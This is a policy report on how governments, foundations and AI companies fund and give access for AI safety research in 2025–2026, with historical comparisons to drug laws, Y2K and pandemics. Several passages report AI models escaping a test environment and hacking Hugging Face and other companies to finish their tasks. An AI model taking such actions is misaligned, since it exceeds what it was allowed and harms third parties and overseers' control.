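President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 keeps American access voluntary too. Developers may offer up to 30 days of early access, which by AISI's estimates could be enough for several weeks of expert red-teaming. But a developer could offer three days, or none, without breaking any rule. The order gives university researchers no access.

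In the EU, the AI Office has been able to demand access to companies' models since 2 August 2026. A company that fails to provide it can be fined for that alone, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the rules. Only the office and the experts it appoints can demand access, so independent researchers in the EU have no more right to see inside a closed model than those in the US.

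Access shortly before release may be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test, which gives his view some support. If he is right, outsiders would need access to earlier versions of a model, which the 30-day American offer doesn't guarantee.

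### When only one of them arrives

If a team's scarcest input limits its work, extra chips don't help while it waits for access to a model. Suppose a university group wins 10,000 Gateway hours to compare an open model with a closed one. It has three months from the start of the award to use them, and it can't postpone that period. If the closed model's developer takes four months to agree to the tests, the group can finish testing the open model, but its remaining hours will expire before it gets access to the closed one.

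Researchers with access to a model may also get too little compute to finish testing it in time. One pass through the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's nine benchmarks takes about 2,400 attempts per model. If a company's usage limit allows 100 attempts an hour, one pass takes a day, and the eight passes needed for a reliable result take eight days. AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Having more chips of its own wouldn't help a team, because the limit applies to the company's machines.

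*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), another study from Geodesic Research, shows that even a small project can need several donors. AISI granted the team time on Isambard-AI, without which it couldn't have trained its models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave credits for their models, which the team used to write training data and grade results. Otherwise, it would have had to pay for that work or find other models to do it. Coefficient Giving, a foundation, funds Geodesic.

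Timing can stall a project even when everyone agrees to help. If a company invites a university group on a Monday to test a model due out that Friday, and the group applies the same day for Gateway time to run its side of the test, it will get that time more than three weeks after the release. AISI can accept such an invitation because it already has the compute it needs.

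## What allied governments, foundations and companies add

In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund that offers alignment researchers grants, compute and expert advice through a single application, so a small team does not need a separate donor for each. Its other backers include Canada, Australia, several foundations and some of the companies whose models AISI tests.

### The Alignment Project, from call to grant

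The UK's AI alignment fund opened on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million, for grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic supplied the compute, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. DIGIT put the cloud credits at up to £5 million. If the £15 million includes those credits, up to a third of it was not cash.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set a brisk timetable in *How to apply*. Applicants had until 10 September to send a short expression of interest, and AISI allowed one week to choose a shortlist. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks, until 15 October, to work on a full proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert AISI assigned to help with the plan and the budget. A panel that excluded the sponsors would judge the proposals, and winners would hear between 5 and 19 November. They would then have a week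 to sign the agreement and another two weeks to start work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced 60 grants for alignment research on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after the call opened and three months after the last planned decision date, though some winners may have heard privately before then. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff would have had to read about 160 every working day to sift them in a week. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals.

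AISI pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A large university can cover a few months of salaries while it waits, but a three-person non-profit may not be able to.

Applicants also worried about hiring. One pointed out in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that a start two weeks after the decision left no time to recruit. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the fund's projects overall. If a team needs three months to find a researcher, a six-month project is half over before that person arrives. The rules also excluded spending on training, and PhD students could not lead a project unless their university employed them. The fund was therefore better suited to paying established scientists than to training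 new ones. It did attract some established scientists from outside the field, including the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

By February the total had grown to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. That averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, so OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 of them. Funding all 101 shortlisted proposals at the same average would have cost £45 million. The fund supported about 60 percent of the proposals that AISI had thought worth a full application. It supported under 8 percent of all 800 applications, but many of those were presumably weak or off the subject.

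Ministers promised a second funding round for summer 2026 in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The round did not open, and by mid-August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had posted a notice on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason, but part of the explanation may be that several of the people who ran the first round had helped to found a new organisation in June. The 41 shortlisted teams that missed out on funding had spent weeks improving their proposals with AISI's help, and a second round could have used that work.

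### The smaller institutes

Canada opened its own AI safety institute in November 2024. (It is also abbreviated CAISI, which here means only the American centre.) The government gave C$27 million to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, to run the institute's independent research programme. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, reports that CIFAR put C$2.4 million into 12 projects in 2025, or 9 percent of the grant. If the grant has to last five years, spending it evenly would take C$5.4 million a year, more than twice as much. A slow first year is normal for a new programme, but researchers had received far less than C$27 million by January 2026.

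In June 2026 Canada pledged C$50 million to the institute in its new AI strategy, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. On 3 December the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced C$2 million more for research on defending against cyberattacks, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

Australia's institute has A$29.9 million over four years. AAP's *AI on a budget* describes a Senate hearing at which David Pocock, an independent senator, asked why this was so modest compared with British and Canadian funding. Only A$3.5 million of it was for that financial year, while AAP put the British institute's annual budget at A$120 million, 34 times as much. The British budget is still 16 times Australia's four-year average. Australia's budget has one advantage over most of the others, which is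 that the government has promised to keep paying after the four years end. The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30 with no end date. That is barely more than the four-year average, so it leaves almost no room for growing needs.

The Asian institutes began inside existing organisations. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology, and South Korea opened one that November at a state electronics laboratory. Each started with a few dozen people at most. In 2024 Singapore gave the role to a university centre for digital trust, which had received S$50 million in 2022, partly for work on privacy and other subjects outside AI safety. Starting this way is quick and cheap, but it makes the institutes' budgets hard to separate from those of their hosts.

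None of these bodies could test every important model alone, so they have shared some of the work. Members of the International Network ran three joint exercises between late 2024 and mid-2025. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B to see whether they got comparable results. The second tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and compared automated grading with human judgement. The third tested agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive data. The exercises have mainly improved testing methods. They gave no early warning about unreleased models, but they covered languages that an English-speaking team would probably have neglected.

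In May 2026, Britain and Australia agreed to share research findings and information about what frontier models can do, and to allow staff exchanges. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* mentions no money. A few months with an experienced British tester could still be more useful than a small grant to an institute with a budget of A$3.5 million a year.

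### Why countries leave the bill to others

Anyone can use published safety research, including countries that paid nothing for it. Economists call this free riding, and it leads governments to fund less research than they would all like.

Suppose three countries could pay for up to four research projects at £10 million each. Each project benefits all three countries equally, whoever pays, and each additional project is less useful than the one before.

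| Project | Cost | Gain to each country | Gain to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £10m | £12m | £36m |
| Second | £10m | £8m | £24m |
| Third | £10m | £4m | £12m |
| Fourth | £10m | £2m | £6m |

A country acting alone will pay £10 million for the first project because it gains £12 million. It won't pay for the second, which would bring it only £8 million. The other two countries reason the same way and, since the first project is already paid for, they spend nothing. The second and third projects are each worth more to the three countries together than they cost, so the countries would gain most by spending £30 million in total, but they spend only £10 million.

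If the three countries pool their money and pay £10 million each for three projects, each gains £24 million and comes out £14 million ahead. That is more than the lone payer's £2 million or each free rider's £12 million. The pool is still fragile, because if one country drops out, the other two will find it worthwhile to fund two projects, and the one that left gets £20 million of benefit without paying.

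Canada contributed C$1 million to the Alignment Project (Government of Canada, 2025), about 2 percent of the eventual £27 million, and Canadians can read whatever the other funders' projects publish. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four projects that Canada's money supports, all at Canadian universities. Each receives C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. In one, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working out how to estimate failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. A pool in which each government pays its own scientists is easier to defend to taxpayers, though it can miss better projects in countries that don't contribute.

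Governments do have selfish reasons to pay. They need some expertise of their own to use other people's research, since a ministry without testers can't tell whether a foreign institute's result applies to the systems its own hospitals run. Some research also mostly helps the country that funds it, such as tests in Korean for Korea or research on attacks against Canadian government systems for Canada. Free riding is therefore likely to hurt general alignment research more than cyber defence or tests in a national language.

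Influence is another motive. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced a joint investment in LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. Canada is putting in C$150 million and Germany €100 million (Gowling WLG, *Investing In Intelligence*, 2026). When reporters asked whether Canada was leading on AI safety, Solomon cited this investment as evidence of a "very leading" role (Karadeglija, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). Canada can also hope for jobs in Montreal. Germany's share is harder to explain by jobs, and it is the best counterexample to free riding here because Germany is paying a large sum for research in another country. Canada's share is still less than a tenth of the C$1.6 billion it may invest in Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models.

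Security may turn out to be the most persuasive reason. In June 2026 the United States restricted the most advanced models to American nationals, and Australian researchers and companies lost access to them, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests*. The academy wants Australia to build up its own AI capability. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian Parliament, argues more narrowly in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that Britain gets to test models early, including Anthropic's Mythos, because it funds its institute, AISI, so well, and that Australia had no such chance. Money has surely helped AISI earn that access, but AISI also started years earlier and employs many former company researchers. Australia could match its budget and still wait a long time for early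 access, and a bigger Australian institute would not have been exempt from an American export rule.

Some foundations are funding work on how countries besides the United States and China can make AI safer. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for example, offered about $10 million for research and other projects, and promised final decisions within eight weeks.

### $160 million in six weeks

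Foundations can move faster than governments and sometimes act on a larger scale. The clearest case is Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founding team includes Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and two colleagues from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. The team wants stronger reasons to trust an advanced system than good behaviour in tests. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and automate much of the work.

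The following month Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). At the exchange rate of OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, the grant is worth about £119 million, more than four times the size of that fund and nearly twice AISI's £66 million annual budget.

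Coefficient Giving took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. AISI's Alignment Project took almost seven months, but it had to compare more than 800 applications, many from people its reviewers had never met, while Coefficient was judging one proposal from well-known researchers. As a foundation, Coefficient also doesn't have to explain a hasty, bad decision to Parliament. An unknown mathematician with a good idea would have had a fairer chance with AISI.

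Of the grant, $108 million is unconditional. The other $52 million, about a third, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. This is a sensible way to deal with doubts about whether Resolution can use all the money well. It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and nobody can know in advance whether it will find them. The conditions let the foundation commit early without paying for posts that stay empty. Governments could do the same, although this is difficult when an appropriation expires at the end of the year.

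The condition also gives Resolution a reason to recruit hard from a small pool. It pays much more than universities and non-profits usually do. Resolution admits in its launch post that experienced researchers are already scarce and that it may make the shortage worse, and it has no plans to train people at the start of their careers. If 20 of its first 60 recruits come from other safety groups, the field gains only 40 researchers. AISI has already lost some of its alignment specialists to Resolution. They may do better work there, with more money and fewer civil service rules, but AISI has to replace them before it can run another fund like the Alignment Project.

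The grant doesn't solve the problem of access to models either. Resolution expects that companies may refuse to share their best models with outsiders who lack strong security, and that companies may sometimes not be the only ones deciding. It hopes that one large organisation can afford security that several small ones could not. Its founders considered joining a company, which would have given them access to models, but stayed outside partly because "we might need to yell" if alignment proves very hard.

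That independence depends on who funds the work. Coefficient is currently Resolution's only funder, and could end the organisation by not renewing its grant. Resolution wants more donors, and expects large new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who grow rich when Anthropic goes public. Much of those donors' wealth would rise and fall with the companies' share prices, although the donors would not be the companies themselves and many would care sincerely about safety. A researcher who found a serious fault in a leading model could therefore lower the value of her own funder's assets.

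### Gifts from the companies under test

Companies have funded outside safety research for some years, at first in small amounts. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with a little over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million in the fund's second set of grants. The Meridian Institute, an independent body, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, the four companies' own association, then took over. One of the grantees was Apollo Research, which also tests the companies' models.

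OpenAI was more careful with its gift to the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more projects that had already passed review. This is fairly believable because AISI had written the call and collected the applications months before. A charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps to administer the grant. But AISI's rules allow each funder to score proposals by its own criteria, so the independence of the selection depends partly on OpenAI choosing not to use that right. The fund also gets a free licence to use whatever the researchers invent and may pass that licence on to others, possibly including the companies.

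Companies may also have a subtler influence through their views on what work suits outsiders. OpenAI argues that frontier companies are in a special position to do research that needs the best models and a lot of compute, while independent teams should explore theory and unusual ideas. This makes some sense, and the field needs more theory. It also suits OpenAI, because outsiders working on theory, such as economists studying incentives, are unlikely to find embarrassing faults in its next product. Outsiders struggle to do research on frontier models largely because the companies control access to the models.

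The largest offer is for a new British laboratory that will study how AI could help people create biological threats. The government has set aside £100 million for it, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have promised £200 million in credits for their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. So two-thirds of the headline £300 million is in-kind support from companies whose products the laboratory will presumably examine.

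The credits probably cost the companies less than £200 million. If running a model costs 40 percent of what customers pay, the cost is £80 million, and less still if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. The laboratory can't use the credits to pay a virologist or buy a freezer. They work only on the donors' own models, which could tempt the laboratory to study those closely and neglect a Chinese open model that a terrorist could download. The laboratory will also need permission to switch safeguards off, which the credits alone don't provide.

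The argument for such gifts is that public bodies could not otherwise afford this much use of frontier models. On price alone, that is right, since £200 million of credits would cost twice the laboratory's public funding, or three years of AISI's present budget. A laboratory that refused such gifts on principle would run fewer tests, and most of the public would probably prefer that it accept them and run more.

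The gift would do harm later if the laboratory came to depend on it. Suppose the laboratory runs 90 large tests a year, 30 with its own money and 60 on the companies' credits. If it publishes a damaging report and the companies don't renew the credits, it can run only 30 the next year. The director can work this out before deciding how to word the report, so the risk of losing the credits could influence the wording even if nobody makes a threat. OpenAI and Anthropic may still withhold new models from AISI, so the laboratory can't assume that their help will continue.

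Governments can reduce this risk without refusing the credits. They could have the companies commit several years of credits at the start, with no right to withdraw them, and let the laboratory publish without the companies' approval. They could also keep enough cash to finish the most important tests if the credits ran out. In the example, the laboratory would spend its own money on the 30 tests the companies would least like to see. The same terms would suit Nvidia's compute pledge. The government had announced few details of the biosecurity laboratory when TechRadar described it, so ministers may still have time to ask for these terms.

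## Whether money follows crises

A crisis evidently doesn't guarantee government money for AI safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Three months later, Britain promised AISI another £120 million, but the American centre, CAISI, was still receiving $10 million a year in November. Both countries have also paid large sums for safety without a crisis, contrary to the common complaint that governments pay only after something has gone wrong.

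### July to November 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible. According to *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (Gokmen, 2026), OpenAI had been testing some of its most advanced models in a controlled setting when they reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to complete their task. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

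The alarm grew in September, when Jacob Coxon, a little-known engineer, resigned from Anthropic, warning about the dangers of AI development. ABC News reports that President Trump then made a series of policy changes. News also emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website for health statistics during training, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google endorsed limiting the pace of AI development, while Trump rejected calls to regulate the industry, according to newspaper reports collected in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, and two days later Britain announced its funding.

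Governments responded in four ways: with money, draft laws, reorganisations and voluntary pledges. Some of these responses were already under way before July.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | Under way before July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Secure AI Development Act | Draft law | Almost certainly |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Draft law | Yes, in a draft of 4 June |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Draft law | Unclear |
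| 2 August | EU AI Office's enforcement powers | Existing law | Yes, on the AI Act's timetable |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledge | Partly, in talks on voluntary standards |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Reorganisation | Apparently not |
| 24 October | British package of about £600 million | Money | Partly |
| November | Four House bills on AI and cyberattacks | Draft laws | Unclear |

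The draft laws came first because a member of Congress can introduce one within days and doesn't have to find money for it. Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up a framework for testing frontier models, on the day OpenAI came forward, so he had almost certainly written it earlier. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that its sponsors had released in June (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

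The AI Kill Switch Act looks more like a reaction to the attack, since Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but they may have written much of the text beforehand. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Broadband Breakfast points out that it might not cover the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. If it had been drafted in response to the attack, it would probably have covered it.

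None of these bills has become law. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four more bills introduced that month. One would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, and another would start a pilot scheme to bring AI specialists from laboratories, universities and companies into the cybersecurity agency CISA. Both would help with the shortage of expertise, but Congress would have to pass the bills and then fund the staff.

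Reorganising agencies is cheaper than increasing their budgets. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates agencies that already exist and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due around 1 February 2027. A good report could lead to a larger budget for CAISI, but so far the force has added a layer of senior officials above a centre with no permanent director. The last director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, around the time Congress was learning of the attack on Hugging Face.

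The voluntary pledges cost the government almost nothing. Six AI companies signed the one-page Accord, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and an independent committee. They promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and the committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Auditors could do some of the testing that CAISI can't afford. But the companies can limit the auditors' access or stop using them, and the arrangement weakens the case for a public tester. In an Associated Press report, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing would play if the largest companies also hire their own evaluators.

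### Britain's October package

Only Britain responded with substantial new money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists items that add up to £621 million, which CNA rounds to £600 million.

| Item | Amount | Position before July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | £120m | Open since 2023 |
| Biosecurity initiative, including a £100m laboratory | £165m | New |
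| Two programmes to defend against cyberattacks | £130m | New |
| Sovereign AI, for investment and research contracts | £120m | Running by early June |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | Announced by March |
| Regional AI partnerships | £30m | Apparently new |
| Chip design academy | £18m | New |
| Prize for solving public problems with AI | £15m | Apparently new |

About two-thirds of the money, £415 million, is for AISI, biosecurity and cyber defence. Much of the rest is industrial policy, and some of it tops up earlier schemes. In early June, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, said the Sovereign AI Unit was "up and running" (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*). The AI Economics Institute dates back at least to a speech she gave in March, covered in AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*. The top-ups may still be new money, but the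 July attack can't have inspired the schemes.

Only AISI's £120 million, 19 percent of the package, is clearly for AI safety research. HM Treasury says the biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats, although TechRadar described it as a place to study how AI could help people create them. Using AI to detect and track threats is public health work, and it need not involve testing whether a model is dangerous. The two cyber programmes will mostly find and fix weaknesses in British systems.

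HM Treasury does not say over what period AISI will spend its £120 million. If the institute spends it over three years, as the AI Economics Institute will do with its £23 million, AISI's yearly budget will rise by 61 percent, from about £66 million to £106 million. If AISI had to spend it all in one year, its budget would almost triple, and it would probably struggle to hire quickly enough. The grant is worth about $160 million, as much as CAISI would receive in 16 years at its present rate.

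### Did the attack cause the spending?

The Straits Times presents the package as a response to growing concern about AI incidents. The incidents probably did make it easier for a Chancellor to defend spending on AISI, and they may have increased the amount. But the timing is weak evidence that they caused the package. In the 100 days from 16 July to 24 October, the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three hacks, the Australian hack, Coxon's resignation and the flaws in PHP. That is one piece of bad news every 20 days on average, so almost any announcement that autumn would have come soon after one.

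Britain also had other reasons to announce money in October. The annual Budget was due on 28 October, and the country had a new Chancellor, John Healey. The largest item announced was for biosecurity, although the incidents involved hacking. AISI had also built a good record before July. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

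AISI's earlier funding is harder to attribute to a crisis. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025, well before the Hugging Face attack and twice as much as in October 2026. The New York Times put the government money behind the institute at £360 million before July. If the October grant is additional, the total is £480 million, three-quarters of which the government committed before the attack. The £100 million for the original taskforce in 2023 also came before any AI disaster, though after the surprise of ChatGPT.

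The American case is the better test because the United States, home to both OpenAI and Anthropic, was more exposed. Congress discussed the attack the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Representative Jay Obernolte told a hearing that the attack "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", FedScoop reported. But he had already proposed $100 million a year for the centre on 25 June, according to Roll Call, so the attack strengthened his case for the money without prompting the proposal.

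Congress had an early chance to act on that argument, but the stopgap budget President Trump signed on 2 September, 43 days after OpenAI's disclosure, kept CAISI at its old funding rate. NIST could not freely move money to the centre either. Congress's January funding deal limited CAISI to $10 million and barred agencies from cutting any programme's funding by more than 5 percent without congressional approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

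The administration requested $27 million for CAISI in its 2027 budget, which James was already analysing in April, so receiving that sum would not show that the attack mattered. A much larger amount, or a special grant outside the normal budget, would be better evidence. The attack may not explain Gold Eagle either, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. The White House announced it on 14 July to carry out a June order, two days before Hugging Face reported the break-in.

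American officials were alarmed well before July. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how, in June, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public use, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. These measures brought CAISI no extra money, and it had little part in the decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, with little effect on what officials did. If the administration can manage a crisis without CAISI, it has less reason to expand CAISI afterwards.

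The evidence from 2026 therefore shows only that the attack was not enough to bring CAISI money, and that AISI had received most of its money without it. Nobody outside the Treasury can say how much of the October grant AISI would have received anyway. A draft of the Budget from early July would be much better evidence of this than the announcement dates.

### Two American drug laws

American drug law is the classic example of a government acting after people died. In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law did not require companies to test medicines for safety before selling them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because its label was false, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't. The agency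 sent nearly all its 239 field inspectors and chemists to recover the bottles. The company later paid a fine of about $26,000.

President Roosevelt signed a new law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Eight months is fast for a major law, but Senator Royal Copeland had introduced the first version in June 1933, and Congress had argued over it for more than four years. The deaths ended the deadlock and led Congress to add the safety rule, but much of the rest of the law was already drafted.

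The next drug disaster, thalidomide, happened mostly abroad. The sedative, which doctors also gave for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide before companies withdrew it. At the FDA, Frances Kelsey refused to approve it. The 1938 law let a company start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected, much as Representative Gottheimer's bill would let an AI model through if reviewers missed their deadline. Kelsey had to keep asking for more evidence to keep the drug from being approved automatically. Some American babies were still harmed because the company seeking approval had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

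After a newspaper told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress took less than three months to pass amendments that ended automatic approval and required companies to show that a drug worked. Work on the bill had again begun before the scandal, with hearings on the drug industry that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959. He mainly wanted lower prices, but Congress dropped the provisions meant to lower them.

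The FDA's budget followed a different course from the law. In 1955 an expert committee recommended that the agency grow three- or fourfold. Its budget rose almost threefold, from roughly $5 million that year to $14 million in 1960, before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. It then rose almost threefold again, to about $40 million in 1965. The thalidomide scandal can't have started this growth, though it may have helped sustain it.

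Even so, the money did not cover the new work. Congress had passed the 1962 amendments in three months. They also applied to drugs approved since 1938, so one of the FDA's main new jobs was to check whether several thousand existing products worked. The agency did not have the staff and took four years to start. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to organise the review, and some cases were still open in the 1980s.

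### The computer emergency team of 1988

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It disabled perhaps 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet at the time. Estimates of the damage ran from $100,000 to $10 million. Administrators who worked out how to stop the worm had trouble telling the others, partly because many had disconnected from the network.

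The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, responded within weeks by setting up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team took reports of attacks, found people who could fix the problem and sent out warnings. DARPA could move this fast because the university already ran a software institute for the Defense Department, so there was no need to wait for Congress to create an agency or for a new organisation to find premises. The institute had opened in 1984 with a five-year contract worth $103 million.

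The team still exists 38 years later. It received six reports of incidents in 1988, 132 in 1989 and more than 137,000 in 2003. A budget based on the first year's work would soon have been far too small, but by then the Defense Department had a team that could show how the work was growing. AISI was in a similar position in October 2026. It already had staff, premises and a record of testing, so the Treasury could enlarge it without first designing a new institution. CAISI had most of these too, which suggests that having a suitable organisation makes a fast response possible but doesn't ensure that a government will fund it.

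### Pandemic budgets after SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

Governments have gone through the cycle of alarm and neglect most often with epidemics. SARS, a coronavirus disease, killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, 44 of them in Canada. Before the outbreak, Canada had a public health branch in its health ministry and an online system that searched the world's news for signs of epidemics. It set up a separate Public Health Agency in 2004 and promised C$665 million for public health over about three years. The agency survived, but the online system stopped sending alerts in 2019, months before COVID-19 appeared.

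Research on SARS faded too. A team in Texas won public money to develop a vaccine and had it ready for human trials by 2016, but could not raise money for the trials. Nobody knows whether that vaccine would have worked against COVID-19, but the trials would have cost very little compared with the economic losses of 2020 and would have given researchers a head start.

The United States has funded preparations for a pandemic that hadn't happened. In November 2005, President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for bird flu, which had killed dozens of people in Asia and none in America. Congress granted about $6.1 billion, or 86 percent of the request, in two parts by the following June. Earlier crises probably contributed to this decision, because SARS and the chaos after Hurricane Katrina in August 2005 had made the threat easier to imagine.

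The Ebola outbreak in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people between 2013 and 2016. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in August 2014, President Obama asked for $6.2 billion in November, and Congress granted $5.4 billion about six weeks later. Roughly $1 billion of this was for a five-year effort to help other countries detect outbreaks. The programme behind that effort had begun in February 2014, before anyone had identified the outbreak, but it had little money of its own until Congress, alarmed by Ebola, funded it.

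In April 2016, with Ebola mostly under control, the administration took $510 million of the remaining money to fight the Zika virus because Congress had not yet funded that work. By early 2018 the five-year money was running down, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention planned to reduce its outbreak work from 49 countries to ten. Congress later provided some more money, so the cuts were smaller than planned, but staff in dozens of countries had already spent months not knowing whether they would keep their jobs.

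COVID-19 was a far larger disaster, but governments again did not provide the money needed to prepare for the next one. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years. Congress never funded the plan as a whole, and in 2023, while people were still dying of COVID-19, it took back about $27 billion of unspent COVID-19 money as part of a budget deal. The World Bank opened a fund to help poorer countries prepare, which raised about $2 billion in its first two years, less than a fifth of the estimated $10.5 billion those countries needed from abroad each year.

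### Repairs before the year 2000

The repair of computers before 2000 is the largest example of spending before the harm occurred. Many old programs stored a year as two digits, so they could read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate pensions, interest or patients' appointment dates. Programmers had warned of this since the 1970s. Organisations checked their software line by line, replaced what they couldn't fix and tested the rest by setting clocks forward.

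The Commerce Department estimated that American companies and public bodies spent around $100 billion preparing for the Y2K bug. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion of that, including $3.35 billion in emergency funding that Congress provided in October 1998. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though the United States lost some of its satellite intelligence for a few days.

Some critics concluded that the problem had been exaggerated, because countries such as Italy had spent much less and also had few failures. They may be right that some of the spending was unnecessary. But Italy could use software that American companies had already repaired, and many of its organisations relied less on old computer systems. It is also hard to show afterwards that money spent on repairs was well spent, because successful repairs leave no visible disaster.

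Funding for the year 2000 repairs lagged behind the warnings. In early 1997, officials estimated that federal repairs would cost $2.3 billion. The final cost was more than three and a half times as high, partly because agencies had not finished counting their systems and partly because programmers who knew the old languages were by then in great demand. The fixed deadline did much to force the spending, since nobody could postpone it. But a known deadline isn't always enough, as the EU AI Office's shortage of specialists in August 2026 showed.

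### The funding nobody remembers

The Morris worm, the three epidemics and the crises behind the drug laws are well known partly because governments responded to them. A steady rise in a testing agency's budget rarely gets into a history book, and few people outside the FDA remember the committee of 1955. People who judge from the cases that come to mind will overestimate how much safety funding follows a crisis.

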